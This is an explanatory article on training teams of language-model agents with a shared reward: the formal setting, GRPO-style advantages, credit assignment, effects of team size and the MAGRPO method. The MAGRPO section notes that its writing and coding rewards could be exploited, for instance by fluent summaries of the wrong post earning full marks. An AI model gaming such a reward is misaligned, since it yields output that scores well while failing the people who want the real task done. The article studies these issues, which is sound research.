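# Training teams of language-model agents on a shared reward, and what team size does to the training

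## How a team of language models is trained on one reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once and scores them only on what they achieve together. Its use on large language models is recent. Zhang (2026) gives a timeline of this work in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and nearly all of it appeared within an eighteen-month period that began in late 2024.

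In this field, an agent is one running copy of a language model with its own context, which contains its instructions, the task, and what has happened so far. It produces text, some of which calls tools or is sent to other agents as messages. Agents that work together on one task form a team. Usually a person organises the team by writing prompts that assign roles, such as planning and checking, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The team attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If every agent receives the same score, the team has a shared reward.

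A team of two agents, a coder and a tester, illustrates how this training works. The coder reads a programming problem and writes a program. The tester reads the same problem and writes unit tests, which run the program on some input and compare the result with the expected one. They exchange drafts and test results for up to four turns. Then an outside program runs the final draft against a hidden set of correct tests, and both agents get a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a very similar team, but they scored it by the share of hidden tests passed and also rewarded each agent for its own part of the job.

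### The formal setting

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma\rangle$. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models almost unchanged. For the coder and the tester, the symbols have the following meanings.

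- $I$ is the set of agents, here two.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state holds everything that is true of the task at one moment: the current draft, the tests, both agents' contexts, unread messages, the tokens each agent has left. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) No agent has access to all of it.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. In a board game an action is a move. Here it is a whole text, such as a sixty-line program or a message about a failing test.
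- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, one text from each agent, turns state $s$ into state $s'$. A new draft replaces the old one, and the tests now give different results.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. The tester receives the draft but none of the reasoning that led to it.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team. It stays at zero until the end and is then 1 or 0.
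- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the attempt ends: four turns.
- $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With a finite horizon it can simply be 1.

Strictly, the agents in a Dec-POMDP act at the same time. A team that takes turns still fits the definition if a waiting agent's action is treated as an empty text.

Each agent acts according to a policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which gives the probability of producing text $a_i$ given the history $h_i$ in its own context. A language model's weights define its policy. The problem is decentralised because each agent's policy depends only on its own history. If the tester discovers that the program crashes on an empty list, the coder cannot use that fact in its next draft until a message or a test report puts it in the coder's context.

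Finding the best set of policies is very hard even in toy problems. By Amato's count, an agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and three steps has 7 possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. That makes 16,384 combinations for two agents and about 2.1 million for three. A fourth step raises the two-agent figure to over a billion. When the actions are whole texts, nobody enumerates the policies. Training instead starts from a language model that can already write code and improves it in small steps.

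### From a score to a change in the weights

Those steps come from the policy gradient. In words: let the team attempt the task, compare its score with some expected level, and make all the text in the attempt more probable if the score was above that level and less probable if it was below. As a formula,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

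$J$ is the team's expected reward, and $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is the direction to move the weights to make a given text more likely. The expected level $b$ is the baseline, and $R - b$ is the advantage. The formula sums over agents because the probability of everything the team wrote is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The same factor, $R - b$, therefore multiplies every agent's part. The coder and the tester don't receive the reward while they work; the optimiser applies it afterwards.

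The baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy and, as long as it does not depend on the action, does not change the gradient on average. One option is to train a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward. For language models this takes a lot of memory and compute, since the critic is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same question as the baseline. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, then used GRPO at scale on a single model, rewarding it almost only for correct final answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A single score at the end can evidently train a model that writes very long texts,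 at least when one agent writes the whole text.

For a team, the group consists of team attempts (the literature calls a complete recorded attempt a rollout). Say the coder and tester try one problem eight times, starting afresh each time, and two attempts pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The advantage of attempt $g$ is

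$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

which gives $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ for each success and $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$ for each failure. Every token that either agent wrote in a successful attempt gets +1.73, and every token from a failed attempt gets −0.58. Text that an agent merely read, such as the problem statement or a test report, gets nothing. Jha and colleagues train in this way, also with eight attempts per problem.

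A success gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts pass. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero, as *VERPO* (2026) points out for its own variant of GRPO, so a problem far beyond the team's ability contributes nothing to its training. That variant does not divide by the standard deviation. Skipping that step would change the earlier example's values to +0.75 and −0.25.

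GRPO assumes that the answers it compares respond to an identical prompt, but across a team's attempts at a problem, only the first prompt is identical. By the second turn, each of the eight coders has a different draft and different tests in its context. Zhao and colleagues attribute a drop in performance to this mismatch. After ordinary GRPO, a team built on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, solved 10.3% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark, down from 17.6% before any training. They instead sample four candidate texts from the same context at every turn, compare only those four, and continue with the best. With this method the team reached 18.1%, slightly above its score before training. The method needs a score after every turn, so a reward that arrives only at the end is not enough.

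### Whose work earned the reward

Suppose in one of the two winning attempts the coder got the program right immediately, and the tester only contributed a faulty test that the coder ignored. The faulty test still gets +1.73. In a losing attempt, the tester may have exposed a real bug that the coder then failed to fix, and the good test gets −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions caused the team's result, and the plain shared reward does nothing to solve it within a single rollout.

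Training on a shared reward relies on repetition across many problems. Good tests appear more often in winning attempts than in losing ones, so training makes them more likely on balance, while its effects on habits equally common in both cancel out. How well this works as a team grows depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise, and theory gives reasons for concern.

Other methods measure each agent's contribution more precisely. Zhang describes counterfactual baselines, which compare the team's result with the result expected had one agent acted differently, and Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over all possible sub-teams. The computation for Shapley values grows quickly with team size, since two agents have four subsets and eight have 256. Giving each role a separate reward takes less computation. Zhao and colleagues reward their tester when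 a known-correct program passes its tests, which penalises wrong tests. On its own, this would also reward trivial tests that any program passes, and only the team's reward discourages those.

The second difficulty is non-stationarity, which *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to policies adapting simultaneously. Each agent's situation keeps changing because its teammates are learning too. For example, simple tests catch the coder's crude mistakes early in training, but they catch nothing once the coder fails only on unusual cases. The tester's earlier behavior is then no longer useful, even though the task hasn't changed.

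Training the agents separately would avoid the moving target, but they may then work poorly as a team. On a path-planning task, Zhao and colleagues trained two small agents separately and then paired them, and the pair solved 16% of the tasks. Agents trained together solved 96%, and this difference is the evidence for joint training. When the researchers swapped the two trained policies between roles, success fell to 6%, which they interpret as a sign of complementary skills. However, the swap puts each policy in a role it wasn't trained for, so the result is better evidence of specialisation by role than of any fit between two particular partners.

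### Weights, updates and information

The coder and the tester can share the same weights and differ only in their prompts and contexts, so that one policy learns from everything both agents write. Alternatively, each can have its own weights, trained only on its own text. MAGRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to teams, uses separate weights. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses a version of MAGRPO that starts all the role policies from one base model.

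Separate weights let agents specialise, but each policy gets less training data and more models have to be held in memory. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a model of 1.7 billion weights, separate weights raised the coder–tester team's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 20.9% to 24.0%. But shared weights did better on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, where the two roles overlap more, scoring 39.6% against 35.2% for separate weights.

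Whether the agents share weights also limits how they can be updated. With separate weights, the optimiser can update all policies after each batch of attempts. This is fast, but each agent learns from data about partners that the same update has just changed. The optimiser can instead update the agents in turn, freezing the tester while the coder learns and then the reverse. Each agent then learns with a fixed partner, but training takes more rounds, each needing fresh attempts. With shared weights, no partner can be held fixed, because any update changes every agent.

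During training, the optimiser can use information that no agent will have at execution: the hidden tests, both agents' full contexts, and the scores of the other seven attempts. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls the idea quite vague and knows of no formal definition, but he counts any use during learning of information that is missing at execution. By that standard, GRPO's group average is a mild case compared with a critic that reads every agent's transcript. Another design centralises execution as well, with one controller that reads everything and chooses all the actions. For language models, that comes close to a single agent with a long context, which is one reason a single agent is a serious alternative to a team.

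### What a trained team has to beat

Designers hope that agents trained on a shared reward will learn to coordinate. The agents should divide the work instead of all starting on the same part, pass on what only one of them has found out, and check one another's results. They should also send a message only when it is useful enough to justify the tokens it takes to write and the space it fills in the reader's context. If the reward depends only on success, agents learn to hold back unnecessary messages only when those messages make the team fail, so some designers penalize communication directly. Jha and colleagues reduce a winning team's reward by up to a quarter, depending on how many tokens it used, and Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, add a penalty for redundant turns and overly long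 messages.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that agents cannot add information about the answer by exchanging messages if their private inputs contain nothing about it beyond what they all already have. Training cannot change this limit. Discussion may still help because it uses more computation on the same input, but it should then be compared with other ways of using that computation. The proof assumes that the agents get no outside feedback. The coder and tester read the same problem, so the proof applies to them until one of them runs the code and gets new information from the result.

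The simplest competitor is best-of-N: N agents attempt the task without communicating, and the team succeeds if any one of them does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.25$, at least one of two isolated coders solves the problem 44% of the time, rising to 68% with four coders and 90% with eight. A coder–tester pair trained to reach 40% would do much better than a single coder at 25%, but worse than two isolated coders. Best-of-N somewhat overstates the performance of isolated agents because it assumes that the right answer among the N can be identified. Hidden tests can identify it in an experiment. Elsewhere, a selection method such as majority vote has to be used, and it will sometimes pick a wrong answer.

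Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which a team beat a single run of one model. The team's lead disappeared in 53 of them once the single model could draw several samples. In one of those studies, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a plain vote over five independent answers reached 74.7%.

The other alternative to a team is one agent with the whole team's token budget. It can draft, test and revise in a single context, so it loses no information by passing messages between agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts, unless something degraded the single agent's use of its context.

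A trained team and a trained single agent should also get the same amount of training, or the experiment may only show that more practice helps. Jha and colleagues give their solo learners as many agent attempts per update as the teams get, with the same token allowance per agent. Zhao and colleagues match the two less closely in their coding comparison. On LiveCodeBench, their trained team of two scored 24.0% and a single agent trained with GRPO scored 18.8%, but the single agent answered once while the team could take four turns. They also tried a single agent that revised its own work, and it did no better. The same team scored 19.0% before training, so joint training added about five points with the workflow unchanged.

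### What "team size" can mean

Papers use "team size" for three quantities. The training team size is the number of agents in the team during training. The deployment team size is the number of agents when the finished policy is used or tested. The third quantity is the number of separately trained policies, which ranges from one to the number of agents in training. For example, a coder and a tester with separate weights make a training team of two with two policies. If two more copies of the trained tester are added afterwards, the deployment team has four agents but still two policies. Jha and colleagues trained a single policy in teams of four and tested it in teams of one to sixteen. In some systems, the number of agents is not fixed in advance because a coordinating agent decides during the task how many helpers to start.

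To find out whether larger teams are harder to train, someone has to train several teams of different sizes and keep everything else equal, including the number of policies. One training run is enough to test whether a trained team still works when agents are added afterward. The two tests can give different results. Training in eights might fail from the start because the reward is too noisy a measure of each agent's contribution, while a policy trained in pairs still works in a team of eight. Training in eights could equally go smoothly but leave habits that break down when a ninth agent joins.

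## Why more agents could make learning harder: game-playing agents and untrained language-model teams

A team of eight that trained together may end up worse than a team of four for two separate reasons. The shared reward carries less information about any one agent's work when seven others also affect it, so it takes more attempts to learn which habits help. The task may also be harder for eight agents to carry out, whether or not they are trained, because they repeat one another's work, pass on mistakes and use tokens on messages. Better credit assignment could fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help if eight agents can't usefully divide the task.

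Most of the theory about the weakened signal predates language-model teams and comes from games, where each agent is a small neural network that controls one player or unit. The evidence on coordination comes from language-model teams whose weights stay fixed, so their failures can't be training problems.

### One agent's share of the reward

Suppose the team's reward is a sum, $R = X_1 + \dots + X_N$, where $X_i$ is agent $i$'s contribution. The contributions are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Then the reward has variance $N\sigma^2$, and its covariance with one agent's contribution is just $\sigma^2$, because the other contributions are unrelated to it. The correlation between an agent's contribution and the reward is therefore

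$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sqrt{N}\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The correlation is 0.5 for four agents and 0.25 for sixteen. The error in a correlation estimated from $n$ attempts is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows in proportion to $N$. For the correlation to be two standard errors above zero, four agents need about 16 attempts and sixteen agents need about 64.

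This count assumes separate weights. If the agents share weights and all do the same job, every attempt supplies $N$ texts for the one policy to learn from. The useful part of the update and the noise then both grow in proportion to $N$, with the noise gaining a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ from the reward and another $\sqrt{N}$ from the summed texts. Because the ratio of useful update to noise stays the same as the team grows, so does the number of attempts needed, although each attempt requires $N$ agents' worth of text. Sharing weights only partly solves the problem, because if each agent had its own reward, the policy could learn from the same texts in about $N$ times fewer attempts.

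### When every agent has to succeed

Few real tasks simply add up the agents' contributions. Often one agent's failure makes the whole attempt fail, and the signal can then fade much faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a matching game. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, initially with equal probability, and the team gets a reward of 1 if all the choices agree. According to the paper's proposition, the probability that a policy gradient estimated from one attempt points in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$.

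The proof covers a slightly different game, in which the team wins only if everyone chooses 1. The change matters because, when any match wins, the pulls towards 1 and 0 cancel exactly at even odds, so the true gradient is zero and no direction is correct. The result holds in the game the proof covers. All agents choose 1 with probability $0.5^N$, which is 25% of attempts with two agents, 6.25% with four and 0.4% with eight. When they do, the update makes that choice more likely for each of them.

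In all other attempts the reward is zero, and because the proposition uses no baseline, the update is zero too. Adding agents therefore wastes more attempts but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. The variance of the gradient falls as the team grows, because most updates are zero. But the average gradient falls faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio, $1/\sqrt{2^N - 1}$, drops from 0.58 for two agents to 0.06 for eight.

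GRPO would have the same problem, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. In this game, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 90% of the time with two agents, 40% with four and 3% with eight.

This argument depends heavily on the starting point. The agents begin with coin flips, can't communicate and get no partial reward, whereas a language model usually begins with some competence. If each of eight agents did its part correctly 90% of the time, the team would succeed in 43% of attempts, and almost every group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. The proposition is best read as a warning about tasks that a team almost never solves at the start.

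### Noise from teammates

A more general result concerns the variance of the gradient. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compare two ways to compute agent $i$'s update. One uses a joint critic, which gives the value of what all the agents actually did. The other uses a local critic, which gives the value of agent $i$'s action averaged over everything its teammates might have done. They prove that the joint version can have more variance, by at most

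$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $B_i$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$, and $\epsilon$ is the most any single agent's action can move the expected reward from its average. The extra variance comes from the teammates' exploration, the random variation in their actions that lets them discover better ones.

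The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a discount below 1, policies that change smoothly with their weights, and action and state spaces that are finite or closed and bounded. It also assumes that both critics are exact, which no trained critic is. It gives only an upper limit on the extra variance, which can grow linearly with the number of agents but need not. If each agent matters less in a larger team, $\epsilon$ shrinks and may cancel the factor $n-1$. For example, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward can never exceed 0.25, whatever the team size. In that case the noise stays bounded but each agent's influence shrinks, which is just as bad for learning.

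### How researchers tried to restore the signal

Several methods use extra information during training to separate an agent's effect from its teammates'. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a centralised critic, which receives the observations and actions of the whole team. They tested this method, MADDPG, on a task with a speaker that knows which landmark is the target and a listener that has to go there. The listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for the same algorithm without a centralised critic. Without one, the speaker could name the right landmark and still get a poor reward because the listener went the wrong way. According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many later methods adopted its critic.

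These results seem to conflict with the theorem of Kuba and colleagues, in which the joint critic is the noisier one. The theorem assumes exact critics, so it leaves out the fact that a critic that takes in every action has an easier prediction to learn, because the teammates' behaviour no longer looks random. The theorem shows that even an exact joint critic still credits an agent with its teammates' good moves, unless something subtracts their effect.

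A counterfactual baseline subtracts them. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced the best-known version, COMA. It gives agent $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the team's eventual reward and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actual actions. The sum is the expected reward if the teammates act exactly as they did and agent $i$ draws a fresh action from its policy. Take the tester whose faulty test the coder ignored in a winning attempt. If the team would have won whatever the tester wrote, both terms are equal and the test gets an advantage of zero, where plain GRPO gave it +1.73.

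Kuba and colleagues prove that this baseline removes the number of agents from their bound, but the noise from the agent's own exploration remains. They derive a different baseline that minimises this noise. In one battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, the second baseline cut the variation in the gradient norm, the size of a training update, by two thirds.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, with one agent per unit and 35 training runs for each method. With three marines, COMA won 87% of battles, and a centralised critic without the counterfactual baseline won 83%. With five marines, the figures were 81% and 67%. The gap would be expected to widen if noise from teammates grows with the team, but two team sizes are weak evidence. They also report that exploration limited larger teams more than the critic did. The counterfactual baseline requires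 a sum over an agent's possible actions, which is feasible for a StarCraft unit with a short list of commands. It is infeasible for a language model that could write any number of different tests, so the baseline has to rely on a few sampled alternatives.

Value factorisation avoids the need for a critic that scores every combination of actions. In *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these values into an estimate for the team. The mixing network is built so that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's value rises. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team therefore gets the best joint action according to the estimate. With eight agents and ten actions each, the search covers 80 values instead of 100 million combinations. However, QMIX can't exactly represent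 tasks where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, such as when two agents must choose the same file format without communicating.

### Training on the team's reward alone

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that methods that use the shared reward directly don't fall well behind others, which suggests that the reward isn't hopelessly noisy. They tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. GRPO derives from PPO. They gave all agents the team's reward and didn't calculate what would have happened had one of them acted differently. They tried one version in which the critic used only an agent's local information and another in which it also used information about the whole game.

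The local version equalled or beat QMIX's median win rate on 21 of 23 StarCraft II maps, and the version with the better-informed critic did so on all 23. A large team alone didn't make the local version fail. With 25 marines, both versions reached a 100% median win rate with at least one form of input, while QMIX reached 85.9%. The methods differed more on a harder map, with 27 marines against 30. The version with the better-informed critic won 93.8% of battles with its best input, the local version won 69.5%, and QMIX won 39.1%.

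These maps differ in many ways besides the number of agents. Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, allows a cleaner comparison. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Yu and colleagues trained separate teams of two to five players.

| Players | Critic with information on the whole game | Critic with local information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
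| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

The two critics did equally well with two players but were 2.3 points apart with five. Both five-player teams played the same game, and their players acted only on local information once trained, so the gap must have arisen in training rather than from a harder game. This is fairly direct evidence that a larger team weakens the learning signal and that a better critic recovers most of the loss.

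Shared weights and long training may have helped plain PPO in these experiments. Sharing weights offsets the loss of signal in the additive example above, and the agents trained for up to ten million game steps on the StarCraft maps. Language-model teams often share weights too, but each of their attempts takes far more compute to generate.

### Thirty agents with one answer between them

A team can also gain little from extra agents because they all think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of 1 to 30 language-model agents with fixed weights. The name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people working in a group each contribute less as the group grows. Their law converts $N$ agents into an effective number of independent ones:

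$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho_N}, \qquad \rho_N = cN^{-\beta}.$$

The correlation $\rho_N$ measures how much the agents' answers coincide. The team's effective size is $N$ when $\rho_N$ is 0 and 1 when $\rho_N$ is 1. The parameter $c$ sets the level of the correlation, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. If $\beta$ is 0, the effective size can never exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing with the team, but more and more slowly.

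In the main experiment, every agent ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. When revising, agents in the debate condition read one another's answers, those in the self-correction condition reread only their own, and those in the placebo condition read answers to unrelated questions. The questions came from two multiple-choice sets (MMLU-Hard and GPQA) and one set of math problems with free numerical answers (GSM-Hard). In the table, the third number in each cell is the effective size of a 30-agent team, calculated from the fitted $c$ and $\beta$.

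| Condition | MMLU-Hard: $c$, $\beta$, size | GSM-Hard: $c$, $\beta$, size | GPQA: $c$, $\beta$, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, no revision | 0.93, 0, 1.1 | 0.43, 0.25, 4.7 | 0.86, 0, 1.2 |
| Self-correction | 0.84, 0.01, 1.2 | 0.34, 0.25, 5.8 | 0.78, 0.01, 1.3 |
| Placebo | 0.65, 0, 1.5 | 0.33, 0.27, 6.3 | 0.53, 0, 1.8 |
| Debate | 0.85, 0, 1.2 | 0.57, 0.01, 1.8 | 0.81, 0, 1.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, copies of one model gave nearly the same answers even before they communicated, so debate did not cause the overlap. On the mathematics problems, the isolated agents' answers varied more, and debate removed most of that variety. Mixing three model families helped on all three sets. On MMLU-Hard, for example, it lowered $c$ in debates from 0.85 to 0.54, which raises the ceiling on the effective number of agents from about 1.2 to 1.9.

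A small effective size isn't always a fault, because agents that all give the correct answer also have an effective size of one. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from having agents reconsider the problem, and whether they debated made little difference. On GSM-Hard, accuracy started at 10% and rose by 18.2 points with self-correction and 16.4 points with debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, task and condition, and it explained at least 97% of the variance in each. A close fit was almost guaranteed, because they fitted the ratio $N_{\text{eff}}/N$, which falls roughly as $1/N$ whenever the effective size barely changes. Predicting the ratio for larger teams is a better test. With parameters estimated from teams of up to five, the law predicted the ratio for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for the main model and 11.9% for the worst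 of three model families. These results apply to agents that do the same job, since agents that divide a task between them aren't supposed to give the same answer.

### When dividing the work costs more than it saves

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams that did divide the work. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models with fixed weights, for 260 configurations in all. In the four designs, agents worked in isolation, talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or both talked to one another and reported to a coordinator. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and each team as a whole had the same maximum number of reasoning steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer.

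The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. On a financial analysis benchmark, the single agent scored 0.349 and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations. On PlanCraft, which sets crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than the single agent's 0.568, with losses of 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

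The 70% loss is the result for the isolated agents. It should not count as evidence against best-of-N, because the program that combined their outputs joined them together without choosing between them.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to all 260 results. The number of agents had no significant effect on its own ($p = 0.487$), but adding agents helped less the better a single agent already did ($p = 0.004$). They derive from this a threshold of about 45% accuracy, above which more agents tend to hurt. The exact figure is unreliable because its calculation uses the coefficient for agent count, which could as easily be zero or negative. The threshold also doesn't explain the largest differences. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 0.344, almost the same as on the financial tasks, yet a team with a coordinator did 19.2% worse. Whether the work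 splits into independent parts seems to matter more.

The study also can't show how performance changes with team size, because its teams had at most four agents and the single agent always had a different design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) covers larger teams that build web applications, but it measures their token use. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that, while total token use kept growing as teams got larger.

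Teams with fixed weights can still learn if they keep notes. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of earlier tasks, which included reusable procedures drawn from repeated successes and a record of what each agent was good at. Over long series of coding, research and database tasks, smaller teams sometimes overtook larger ones when the memory helped them reuse experience. Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect of team size depends on how the memory is organised. If each agent has a private memory, a larger team splits its experience among more agents, much as separate weights split the training data. A common memory keeps the experience together, but when more agents write to it, each has more irrelevant notes to search through.

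## Two models trained together to write and to code: MAGRPO and its actor-critic successors

Multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO) trains language models with separate weights on one shared reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and tested it on pairs of small models that write texts or programs together. Among the methods Zhang surveys, MAGRPO is the first to treat language-model collaboration systematically as cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. In 2026, the same group at Northeastern University introduced two successors, both of which add a critic.

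Much of the earlier work on training several language models gave each agent its own reward. Liu and colleagues argue that such rewards take careful design and can set the agents against each other, and they illustrate this with a small game. Two agents each choose A or B. The team scores 10 if both choose A, 7 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose B. Suppose a designer splits the 10 evenly but divides the 7 so that the agent that chose B gets 6 and the other gets 1. An agent whose partner chooses A then does better with B, and the pair can settle on 7 instead of 10. If each agent receives the full team score instead, switching to B when its partner chooses A lowers its reward from 10 to 7.

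A shared reward doesn't always lead to the best outcome, though. In a game where two agents each choose A or B, the shared reward might be 10 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and nothing if their choices differ. A pair that has learned to choose B is stuck, because neither agent can increase the reward by switching alone.

### One training step

In MAGRPO's coding team, a helper writes a function called `aux`, and a main coder writes the function that the problem requires, which can call `aux`. They write at the same time, so the main coder has to predict what `aux` will do.

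1. The trainer picks a problem and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Each agent writes a group of $G$ responses. The trainer joins the helper's first response to the main coder's first, the helper's second to the main coder's second, and so on. With $G = 4$, eight responses make four programs.
3. A scoring program gives each of the four programs one reward.
4. If the task has more turns, the trainer adds each agent's response and any feedback to that agent's history, and both agents write again.
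5. After the last turn, the trainer computes one advantage for each turn of each attempt.
6. The optimiser updates the two sets of weights separately, each on its own agent's text, but with the same advantages.

The advantage of attempt $g$ at turn $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)},$$

where $R_t^{(g)}$ is the total reward from turn $t$ to the end. If the four programs earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Both agents get −0.4 for the worst program, even if only the helper's function was broken.

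MAGRPO simplifies ordinary GRPO by leaving out the division by the standard deviation and the limit on how far one update can move the policy. Unlike some later methods, it doesn't scale the two roles' rewards separately. Liu and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, although their appendix lists a small one for the writing tasks.

In the published MAGRPO algorithm, each of the $G$ attempts continues on its own path, so after the first turn the group average combines attempts with different histories. Zhao and colleagues found the same mismatch in ordinary GRPO. In a 2026 description of MAGRPO, its developers instead had the agents write several new joint responses from every history they reached. The responses being compared then share a history, but the number of attempts multiplies with every turn.

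### What the rewards measured

For the writing tasks, both agents ran Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. In the first task, one agent wrote a brief summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one. In the second, they turned the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction, with one agent writing the background and the other the methods. Neither agent had access to the other's text.

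The reward combined three simple measures. The first compared the two texts' lengths and vocabularies. A detailed summary earned full marks for length if it was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the brief one. The second measured how many words the texts shared, as a stand-in for consistent style. The third counted the kinds of transition words, such as those that mark a contrast or an example. None of these measures compared the texts with their source. The two models could therefore earn full marks for fluent summaries of the wrong post, and Liu and colleagues warn that such a simple reward is open to exploitation.

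The coding reward had four levels, and a program could earn points at each level only if it had passed the previous ones. The first three levels required the program to define both functions, contain no syntax errors, and pass at least some unit tests, with more points for more tests. The last level gave a cooperation bonus if the main function called `aux`, and a larger bonus if the main function also did substantial work of its own. The reward did not measure whether `aux` improved the program.

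Both coders used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They trained on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the group built. Many HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, are too small to divide. On these, the main coder tended to learn only to wrap `aux` in a second function, which made training unstable. CoopHumanEval keeps the HumanEval problems that divide naturally and adds new ones.

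The table gives writing results as a percentage of the maximum reward and coding results as the percentage of unit tests passed. The larger single model had four billion weights for writing and seven billion for coding, about as many as the two agents together.

| Method | Summaries | Introductions | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger single model, untrained | 36.7 | 44.9 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
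| Larger single model, trained | – | – | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 42.5 | 40.1 |
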